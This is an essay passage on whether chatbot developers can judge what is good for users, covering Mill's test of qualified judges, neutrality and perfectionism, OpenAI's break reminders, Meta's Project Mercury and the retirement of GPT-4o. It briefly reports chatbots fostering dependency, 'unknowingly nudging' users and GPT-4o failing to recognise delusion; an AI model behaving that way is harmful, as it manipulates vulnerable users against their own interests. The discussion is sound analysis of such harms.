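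Applied to chatbots, the test requires people who have had both close friends and a companion chatbot for long enough to know what each is like. They must have been free to choose either, so someone who is housebound or has just moved to a new town would not qualify, and neither would someone who gave up a chatbot because their family was ashamed of it. They must also still be able to enjoy both, which rules out anyone who finds every conversation with a machine ridiculous or can no longer stand being with other people.

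Companies do not routinely have this information. A company might see from its logs that someone used a chatbot every night for a year, stopped for six months and then came back. It would not know whether the person spent those months with friends, or whether they came back because the friends had moved away. Participants in the month-long trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues were not asked to choose between a chatbot and anything else. The social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues comes closer to Mill's test. Its participants were paid to cut down, and they went on using the apps less after the payments stopped. Mill might take this as a mild preference for less social media among people who had tried both heavier and lighter use. But Allcott and colleagues explain it by habit, and the behaviour would look the same under either explanation.

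Qualified judges can also become scarce before anyone asks them. For a question about skill, they are people who can do a task themselves and have also had an AI do it for them. Someone who has only delegated their programming might prefer to keep doing so, but in Mill's phrase they "only know their own side of the question". In an early pilot of their trial, Shen and Tamkin found that about a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. If that becomes normal among beginners, fewer people will be able to say what it is like to program without help.

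### Selection and changed tastes

A company that chose judges from among its current users would get a biased answer. Suppose that 1,000 people with friends use a companion chatbot for a year, and that 600 of them end up preferring their friends' company and 400 the chatbot's. If 480 of the 600 cancel their subscriptions but only 40 of the 400 do, the remaining users are 120 who prefer their friends and 360 who prefer the chatbot. A survey of them would find that 75% prefer the chatbot, compared with 40% of the original group. A researcher who interviewed only the people who had cancelled would find that 92% preferred their friends. To avoid both errors, researchers would have to track everyone who started, including those who left.

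Following every user would not solve the problem of changed tastes. Two years with a chatbot companion that is always patient might make friends seem tiresome, and Mill would then say that the person had lost the ability to enjoy them. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, and it threatens to make the test worthless, because if everyone who prefers the chatbot must have lost the capacity for friendship, no one's preference can count as evidence against friendship.

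The test is fair only if researchers can establish who is still able to enjoy both the chatbot and evenings with friends without looking at which they prefer. Researchers could sample people's moods during evenings with friends. Someone who enjoys those evenings as much as they did two years ago has not lost the capacity, so their preference for the chatbot should count. Someone who no longer enjoys them is harder to classify, because they may have lost the capacity or may have learned that these friends were never good company.

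Suppose a company overcame these problems and found that nine in ten qualified judges preferred their friends. The significance of this result would depend on why the judges' preference matters. If friendship is better because informed people prefer it, the test applies a desire theory, not perfectionism. If friendship is better regardless of what people prefer, and experience helps them see this, their preference is evidence for a perfectionist judgment. Similarly, people who read both French and English are the best judges of whether a translation is faithful, even though their judgment doesn't make it faithful.

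The sceptic can object that nobody can check the judges' verdict against the value of friendship, the way one can check a translation against the original. The company would have to assume that experience makes people better judges of value, which its data do not establish.

But the same objection would count against every other source of evidence about the good. Philosophers who put friendship on the list of good things also rely on considered judgments. If such judgments are evidence, it would be strange to accept those of a philosopher who has never used a companion chatbot and dismiss those of a thousand people who have had both chatbot companions and human friends. Premise 3 therefore seems too strong, since anyone who accepts it must give up most of the grounds for believing in perfectionist goods. That consequence is a problem for a sceptic who objects only to user data, though not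 for one who doubts all such goods.

This argument is of limited use to developers because it applies to considered judgments from people with wide experience, and neither a thumbs up nor a long session is one. A developer could collect such judgments, but would have little advantage over a university, since most of the work would be learning about people's lives away from the chatbot.

### Where every theory agrees

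A company can avoid the sceptical argument if it acts only where it needs no perfectionist premise. Take a user who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning, gets no pleasure from the last two hours, is exhausted at work and has tried several times to stop. A hedonist will object that the late hours bring no pleasure and make the next day miserable. A desire theorist will object that the user is not doing what they want. Most objective-list theorists will agree with both and may add that losing self-control is bad. The company can offer to lock the app at midnight without deciding which theory is right. Justificatory neutrality also permits the offer, since nearly everyone shares the values involved.

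The theories agree less often than the example suggests. If the user enjoys every minute until three and sleeps late the next day, a hedonist may see nothing wrong, even though the user keeps resolving to stop. If the user is tired and unhappy but has never wanted to stop, a desire theorist may hesitate to call the use bad. A company that wanted everyone's agreement would have to confirm both that users want to stop and that they would be happier if they did. Offering an optional daily limit, like the one in the social media experiment, gives evidence of whether users want to stop, and comparing people's moods with and without the limit would give evidence of whether stopping makes them happier.

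Given agreement, a perfectionist who wanted the midnight lock can have it. But the perfectionist reason is then unnecessary, because the company could keep the lock without it.

Asking what a company would do if users stopped objecting to their late nights can show which reason it is acting on. Suppose next year the same person still talks until three but says they are happy with it, and their mood and work are fine. A company that offered the lock because people wanted help would stop suggesting it. If a company kept pressing the lock on them, it would need another reason, most likely that it thinks these late nights are bad however the user feels. Agreement between theories cannot support that reason, because the theories no longer agree about this case.

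Even if most people without close friends turn out to be unhappy and to want friends, that would not show whether the few who are content alone are missing something good. A perfectionist might reply that a theory that lists friendship as a good has then proved accurate wherever others can check it, so perhaps we should trust it about these few people too, as we trust a thermometer that has matched other instruments many times. But nobody doubts that the thermometer is measuring the same quantity each time. The dispute about people who are content alone is over whether friendship is good apart from making people happy and satisfying their desires, and cases in which it does both cannot settle that.

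### Two reasons for the same reminder

OpenAI's break reminder is a real policy that combines data and values. After a long session, users saw a message that they had been chatting a while, with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI presented the reminder as a way to keep users in control of their time, and said it wanted to help them "thrive in all the ways you want". A perfectionist could use the word "thrive", but "in all the ways you want" lets users decide what thriving is.

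A company could defend the reminder by saying that many people chat for longer than they mean to, and that a reminder helps them do what they have decided to do. It could instead say that hours of talking to a machine are a poor way to spend an evening, and that a reminder will lead some people to spend it better. Only the second argument relies on a contested view of what makes a life good.

People making either argument could cite the same experiment. Suppose a company shows the reminder in a random half of long sessions, and 20% of users leave within five minutes of seeing it, against 8% at the same point in sessions without it. The company would know that the reminder causes about 12 users in 100 to leave. A defender of self-control would say that impulse had been carrying these users along, while a defender of better evenings would say that the reminder had rescued them from a worthless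 one. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either description, so citing it cannot make the justification neutral. If the company cited only the figure, its users could not tell which value premise it had used.

The company's reason for the reminder affects how it would design it. If the aim is self-control, users should be able to turn the reminder off, and the company should check whether those who left the chatbot were glad they did. If the aim is better evenings, the company has a reason not to let people turn it off, and to show it more often to those with few friends. If people closed the chatbot and watched television alone, the reminder would have failed by the second aim but not by the first, provided that television was what they wanted.

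Even the argument about self-control rests on a value judgment, that people should spend their time as they have decided to. Someone who thinks the best evenings are the ones that don't go to plan might reject it, but users who disagree can press "Keep chatting". The judgment is neutral in a weaker sense, because people with very different ideas of a good life can accept it and because the standard it applies is each person's own plans.

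A neutral aim is not always enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state that promotes one religion because this effectively keeps the peace. Peace is a neutral goal, but some writers think the policy is still not neutral, and that states should not pursue neutral goals by favouring one acceptable way of life over another. Suppose a chatbot company's data showed that lonely users felt better when they joined a church. Nearly everyone thinks relieving unwanted loneliness is good, and the finding might be accurate. But if the chatbot steered lonely atheists towards church, they could reasonably complain that the company was promoting religion. Steering lonely users towards a busy social life is a milder case of the same problem.

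A perfectionist need not accept neutrality as the right standard. Defenders of neutrality often appeal to respect for persons, but on one view in the encyclopedia entry, respecting people means respecting their ability to reason, including their ability to change their minds. On this view, an authority can favour a conception of the good and still respect people, as long as it gives them sound reasons. A company that held this view could write, "We think an evening with friends would do you more good than this, and here is why." That would be more presumptuous than OpenAI's message but also more open, and a user could argue with it.

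On the opposing view, respect extends to convictions that people have reached reasonably and that are part of who they are. Most people who stay up late to chat are hardly acting on such a conviction, so a reminder would not insult them. It might insult someone who regards the chatbot as their partner and has thought carefully about it. A company that followed this view would therefore have to treat these two kinds of user differently, even if their session lengths were identical.

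Some perfectionists accept a limited form of neutrality. Steven Wall proposes that where reason cannot rank two ideals of life, a state that promotes the good should support them even-handedly. A company that adopted this principle might decline to rank a sociable life above a solitary life of study, but still discourage a life spent entirely talking to a chatbot. It would then have to explain why reason can rank that life below the others, and it could not do so from a record of time spent.

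Sharma and colleagues think that people must discover their values for themselves, and they reject training AI systems to embody values that someone has decided in advance are good. A perfectionist could still use their data for a purpose they did not intend. But the data measure how far a conversation might move people from their own values, and a perfectionist sometimes wants people to move in that direction. Suppose a chatbot pressed a user who valued solitude into going out every night, and the user later said that going out had never been what they cared about. The study's method would count this as harm, while a perfectionist who ranks company above solitude might count the change as an improvement.

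## Whether developers know more than others

A company that takes its value premise from elsewhere could still claim to know better than anyone how its product affects people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to claiming this in an August 2025 post, which Kellogg (2025) copied in *Bluesky Thread*. Altman wrote that OpenAI has "much better tech to help us measure how we are doing" than makers of earlier technologies had. For example, ChatGPT can ask users about progress on their short-term and long-term goals. He called this his current thinking, not OpenAI's official position.

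In the same post, Altman said he would be proud if people got good advice, moved towards their own goals and grew more satisfied with their lives over years, even if they relied on ChatGPT a lot. He would think it bad if they felt better after talking to it but were "unknowingly nudged away" from their longer-term well-being, however they define it. The method he suggests would miss these people, because they cannot report a nudge they have not noticed. To detect the harm, OpenAI would have to follow users for years and compare them with similar people who had used ChatGPT less.

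### What a developer can see

The developer's clearest advantage is in studying rare events. Severe potential for distorted action, for example, occurred in 1 in 6,000 conversations on Claude. According to Phang and colleagues, the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT produced 31,857 conversations, so an event that rare would occur about five times. In Anthropic's sample of 1.5 million conversations, it would occur about 250 times, which is enough to look for patterns.

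Developers also see things that people would hesitate to put in a survey. Anthropic found users who treated Claude as a parent or a divine authority, and some who called it "Daddy" or "Master". In about 1 conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. People in that state are unlikely to answer a university survey.

A developer can change its chatbot for a random group of users and observe the effects. Outsiders can do something similar with an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did. But their participants talked to the chatbot because they had joined a study, whereas a developer could study people who had started using it of their own accord.

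The last advantage is a long record of the same person's use. For each heavy voice user who had been active on at least 14 days, Phang and colleagues fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that contained a given emotional cue. A rising line can show a change in one person that does not appear in the average. But their record covered only three months, and Anthropic's study had no such record. Anthropic says it can observe only "snapshots" of people's use and keeps Claude.ai conversations for a limited period, so it had to study changes over a year in the conversations that users had rated. Deleting old conversations protects users' privacy, but a company that does so cannot claim to have a years-long record of those users.

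### What a developer cannot see

Phang and colleagues describe several limits of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not collect much of the basic information they wanted to adjust for, such as users' gender or previous experience with AI. It had no record of a divorce or a new job unless the user mentioned it. Even then, the researchers would not have known, because automated classifiers labeled the conversations and the researchers saw only the labels. The logs may therefore contain facts about people's lives that the company has good reason not to look at.

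OpenAI can ask users for these facts, but getting people to fill in surveys is hard, and those who do may differ from those who don't. For example, someone who resents how much they use ChatGPT might close a pop-up survey that a contented user would answer.

Phang and colleagues also believe that OpenAI should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and let them opt in, particularly if the aim is to look for harm. This rule is sensible, but OpenAI does not ask users to opt in before it replaces a model, which may affect their well-being more than most experiments would. The odd result is that a company can change how a chatbot treats hundreds of millions of people without asking them, but can run a proper experiment on the effects only with volunteers.

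Developers may also have data they haven't examined. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began the project with MIT in 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for well over a year. The new voice mode inspired the project. People who tested it before release thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

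### Project Mercury

A company may also learn something about its users and keep it to itself. In 2020, researchers at Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury, which measured how people felt after they deactivated Facebook. Press reports differ on whether it also covered Instagram. According to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The public learned of this in November 2025 from a court filing by lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other platforms.

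According to the filing, Meta did not publish the results or pursue the research further, and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) adds that staff privately told Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

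Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. Meta also says the plaintiffs take its documents out of context, as Jacobs reports in *Meta shut down an internal study*. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose which passages to quote, and they had as much reason to choose damaging ones as Meta had to keep them private.

Meta's complaint about the method may have some merit. Participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better after years of bad press about social media. But Meta could have repeated the study with a comparison group who gave up something else with a bad reputation, such as a compulsive phone game. If the people who gave up Facebook still improved more, expectation would be a much less likely explanation. Meta's account would also be more convincing if the company could show that it had abandoned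 studies with flattering results for the same reason.

Later court cases have not resolved whether the study was sound, since settlements end disputes without testing the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a Kentucky school district's claims against the platforms. That case was due to be the first of its kind to reach a jury, but Meta settled it on undisclosed terms, according to Thubron, in *Meta settles a lawsuit that said it addicted students*. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge has also approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states over claims that it hid harms to young people.

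In a separate case, a New Mexico jury found in March 2026 that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that the penalty is $375 million and that Meta will appeal. If the verdict stands, it will be a reason to distrust what Meta discloses, but it is not evidence about whether a week without Facebook relieves loneliness.

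### What published findings are worth

Suppose a company runs sixteen studies of a product, and twelve of them suggest that it does harm. The company publishes all four favourable studies but only three of the unfavourable ones. The record then looks balanced to outsiders, and the company can point to the three bad results as proof of its candour.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published unfavourable results about their own products. OpenAI and its partners at MIT reported that people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Anthropic reported that users tended to like potentially disempowering conversations, and that these seemed to become more common over a year. Such findings deserve more trust than flattering ones, because a company has less reason to publish them. But a company that publishes them may still have left out worse ones.

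The trial with MIT had a better safeguard. The researchers registered their main questions before they began, and the MIT team wrote its own paper. If the results had never appeared, outsiders could have noticed and asked why. They had no such way to notice that Meta had not published Project Mercury. A company could register a planned analysis of its logs in the same way.

Companies also choose what to emphasise. The first finding listed in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary OpenAI wrote with MIT, is that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. The summary reports further down that the people who used ChatGPT longest had worse outcomes. A critic with the same results might have started with that finding.

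### The removal of GPT-4o

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and began removing the older models from ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this was so users "don't have to pick depending on each task". Nick Turley said in an interview, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, that cost had not been the reason and that users had repeatedly told OpenAI they would love ChatGPT to choose the right model for them.

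He may well have been right about most users. But according to Platformer, the decision led to the largest user backlash in the company's history. The next day, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers. He promised that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to support the model, and would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew it (Willison, 2025). He also admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

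*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person called it "my safe haven", and another had used it as a partner in a creative business. Some objected to OpenAI's paternalism, and one compared the company to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" In Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, a Reddit user blames OpenAI's changes for worsening depression and a relapse into an eating disorder.

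These posts show what some people felt, but not how many felt it. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are writing for an audience. The posts may not always be in the users' own words. An OpenAI employee whose messages Kellogg copied said many of the private pleas he received to bring back GPT-4o were "clearly written by 4o". A person can mean every word of a letter a chatbot drafted, but a reader can't tell which parts came from the person.

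On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said that newer models now had better personalities and more options for adjusting their tone, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. Fifteen days may be enough time to move a spreadsheet template, but it is not long for someone to prepare to lose what they regard as a companion.

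The 0.1% figure supports OpenAI's argument that keeping GPT-4o available served few people, but not the claim that losing it would do little harm. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so most people could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The figure also doesn't measure how much each person would lose.

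Protest peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort them by content. Among the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% appealed to trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% to its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% to users' rights, while 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. (A post could give two reasons.) Only 2% of all the posts that could be classified were mainly about finding an alternative. The percentages describe campaigners' posts, not the views of GPT-4o's users in general.

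Users also complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. But a reply can be empathetic by a clinician's standard and still feel wrong to someone used to a different manner. OpenAI took the complaint seriously enough to change the personality of later models.

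OpenAI may have had another reason for retiring GPT-4o. In August 2025, it acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff later called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. OpenAI did not give this reason in its retirement announcement. The announcement was more neutral as a result, because OpenAI avoided telling users that their attachment was unhealthy, but users and outside researchers had no claim about harm to examine. If OpenAI believed that the model was bad for the people most attached to it, it could have said so and published its evidence.

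OpenAI could compare how often each model failed in dangerous conversations, which no user could do. Users knew how the model fitted into their lives, what they had tried before and what they would turn to next. Neither OpenAI nor the users knew whether the users would be better off a year later without it. OpenAI could have learned something about this by asking for volunteers, retiring the model a few months early for a random half of them, and regularly asking both halves how lonely they were and how often they saw other people. It was going to withdraw the model anyway, so the experiment would only have changed when half the volunteers lost access.

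### Clinicians, researchers and inherited wisdom

A clinician sees far fewer users than a developer does, but can ask them about their sleep, their marriage and what happened after they took a chatbot's advice. But clinicians mostly meet people who are already unwell, so they may overestimate how often chatbots do harm and know little about contented users. They also disagree with one another. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians in 2025 to grade ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

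That October, OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight researchers and clinicians who work on mental health and the effects of technology. A council like this can suggest what to look for in the company's data and recommend changes, but OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions. OpenAI also chose the members. They would be a stronger check if they could see the company's unpublished results and publish their disagreements.

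Independent researchers have fewer users to study, but several of the most useful experiments did not need a company's data. Allcott and colleagues measured lack of self-control with an app that people installed on their own phones. Independent researchers can also follow people after they leave a product, which is hard for a developer to do once those people have closed their accounts. They are less able to find rare harms or to study heavy users who never volunteer for research.

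Anthropic's constitution appeals to an older source, humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. Many generations built up this wisdom by watching how friendships and families turned out, often over whole lifetimes, and no chatbot company has yet had the chance to watch its users for that long. But the wisdom is about people and may not carry over to chatbots. For example, a friend who is available at every hour might be neglecting their own life, whereas a chatbot gives up no free time by being available. People have also learned to disapprove of both encouraging isolation and moralising, and avoiding one can lead to the other. An experiment might show developers how often a chatbot can mention a user's friends before it becomes a nag, which can't be worked out from the accumulated wisdom alone.

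A company that relies on inherited opinion about what is good for people does not claim to know more about it than others do. Its data can show at most whether its chatbot isolates people. Inherited opinion can be wrong, as the Puritans in Mill's example were about the theatre, but anyone can dispute it without access to the company's data.

### The charge of technocracy

Economists who advise governments on happiness have faced a similar question about their authority. In *Happiness Economics as Technocracy* (2020), Singh and Alexandrova argue that happiness economics is open to the charge of technocracy, roughly the rule of experts over matters that citizens should decide. Experts decided that people's ratings of their own happiness should guide policy, and how to weigh those ratings against other things people value, such as liberty or fairness. Economists may still seem to defer to the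 public because the ratings come from the public.

The charge is more serious against a chatbot company than against a government. Voters can remove a government that relies on experts they distrust, and its statistics are usually public. If a company decides that a lower dependence score is better and trains its chatbot accordingly, users may never find out. GPT-4o's defenders could not inspect and dispute a measure of harm. They could only post online, cancel their subscriptions or switch to a competitor.

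A happiness economist can reply that governments that refused to measure happiness would still pursue something, probably whatever they already measure, such as economic growth, rather than leave the decision to the public. Likewise, a chatbot company that stopped measuring loneliness would still have its engagement and revenue figures. An explicit measure is also easier to criticise than an executive's hunch about what users need.

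This is a good reply to anyone who wants companies to stop measuring well-being, but it does not justify letting them choose the measures alone and keep the results private. A company could publish its measures before using them, explain why it counts each result as good or bad, and let users object. The company would still make the final decision, but users would know what they were objecting to.

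### Opening the data to others

Developers would lose much of their advantage if outsiders had the same data. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The Commission can demand this without accusing a company of breaking the law, but the companies have to give their answers only to the Commission, not to the public. After it sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, its staff took until September 2024 to publish a report on the answers, and a chatbot company may replace its model several times in that period.

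A California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services. These counts will be public, but a rise could mean either that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at detecting it. The counts also leave out users whose distress the chatbot missed.

Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers apply for unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including risks to people's mental well-being. The researchers choose the question, so a company cannot prevent a study by declining to run it. However, the scheme covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the chatbot, or the search engine built into it, as very large.

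Access of this kind would reduce users' privacy, because chat logs contain confessions that people would not want a university or a company to read. But researchers might not need to read them. OpenAI has published the instructions for the classifiers that Phang and colleagues used, and those classifiers can return counts without showing anyone the text. An outside team could write its own classifier for signs of isolation, have the company run it on chats from a random sample of consenting users, and survey the same people about their friends. The team would need a way to check that the company had run the classifier as written, and a contract that let the team publish whatever it found.
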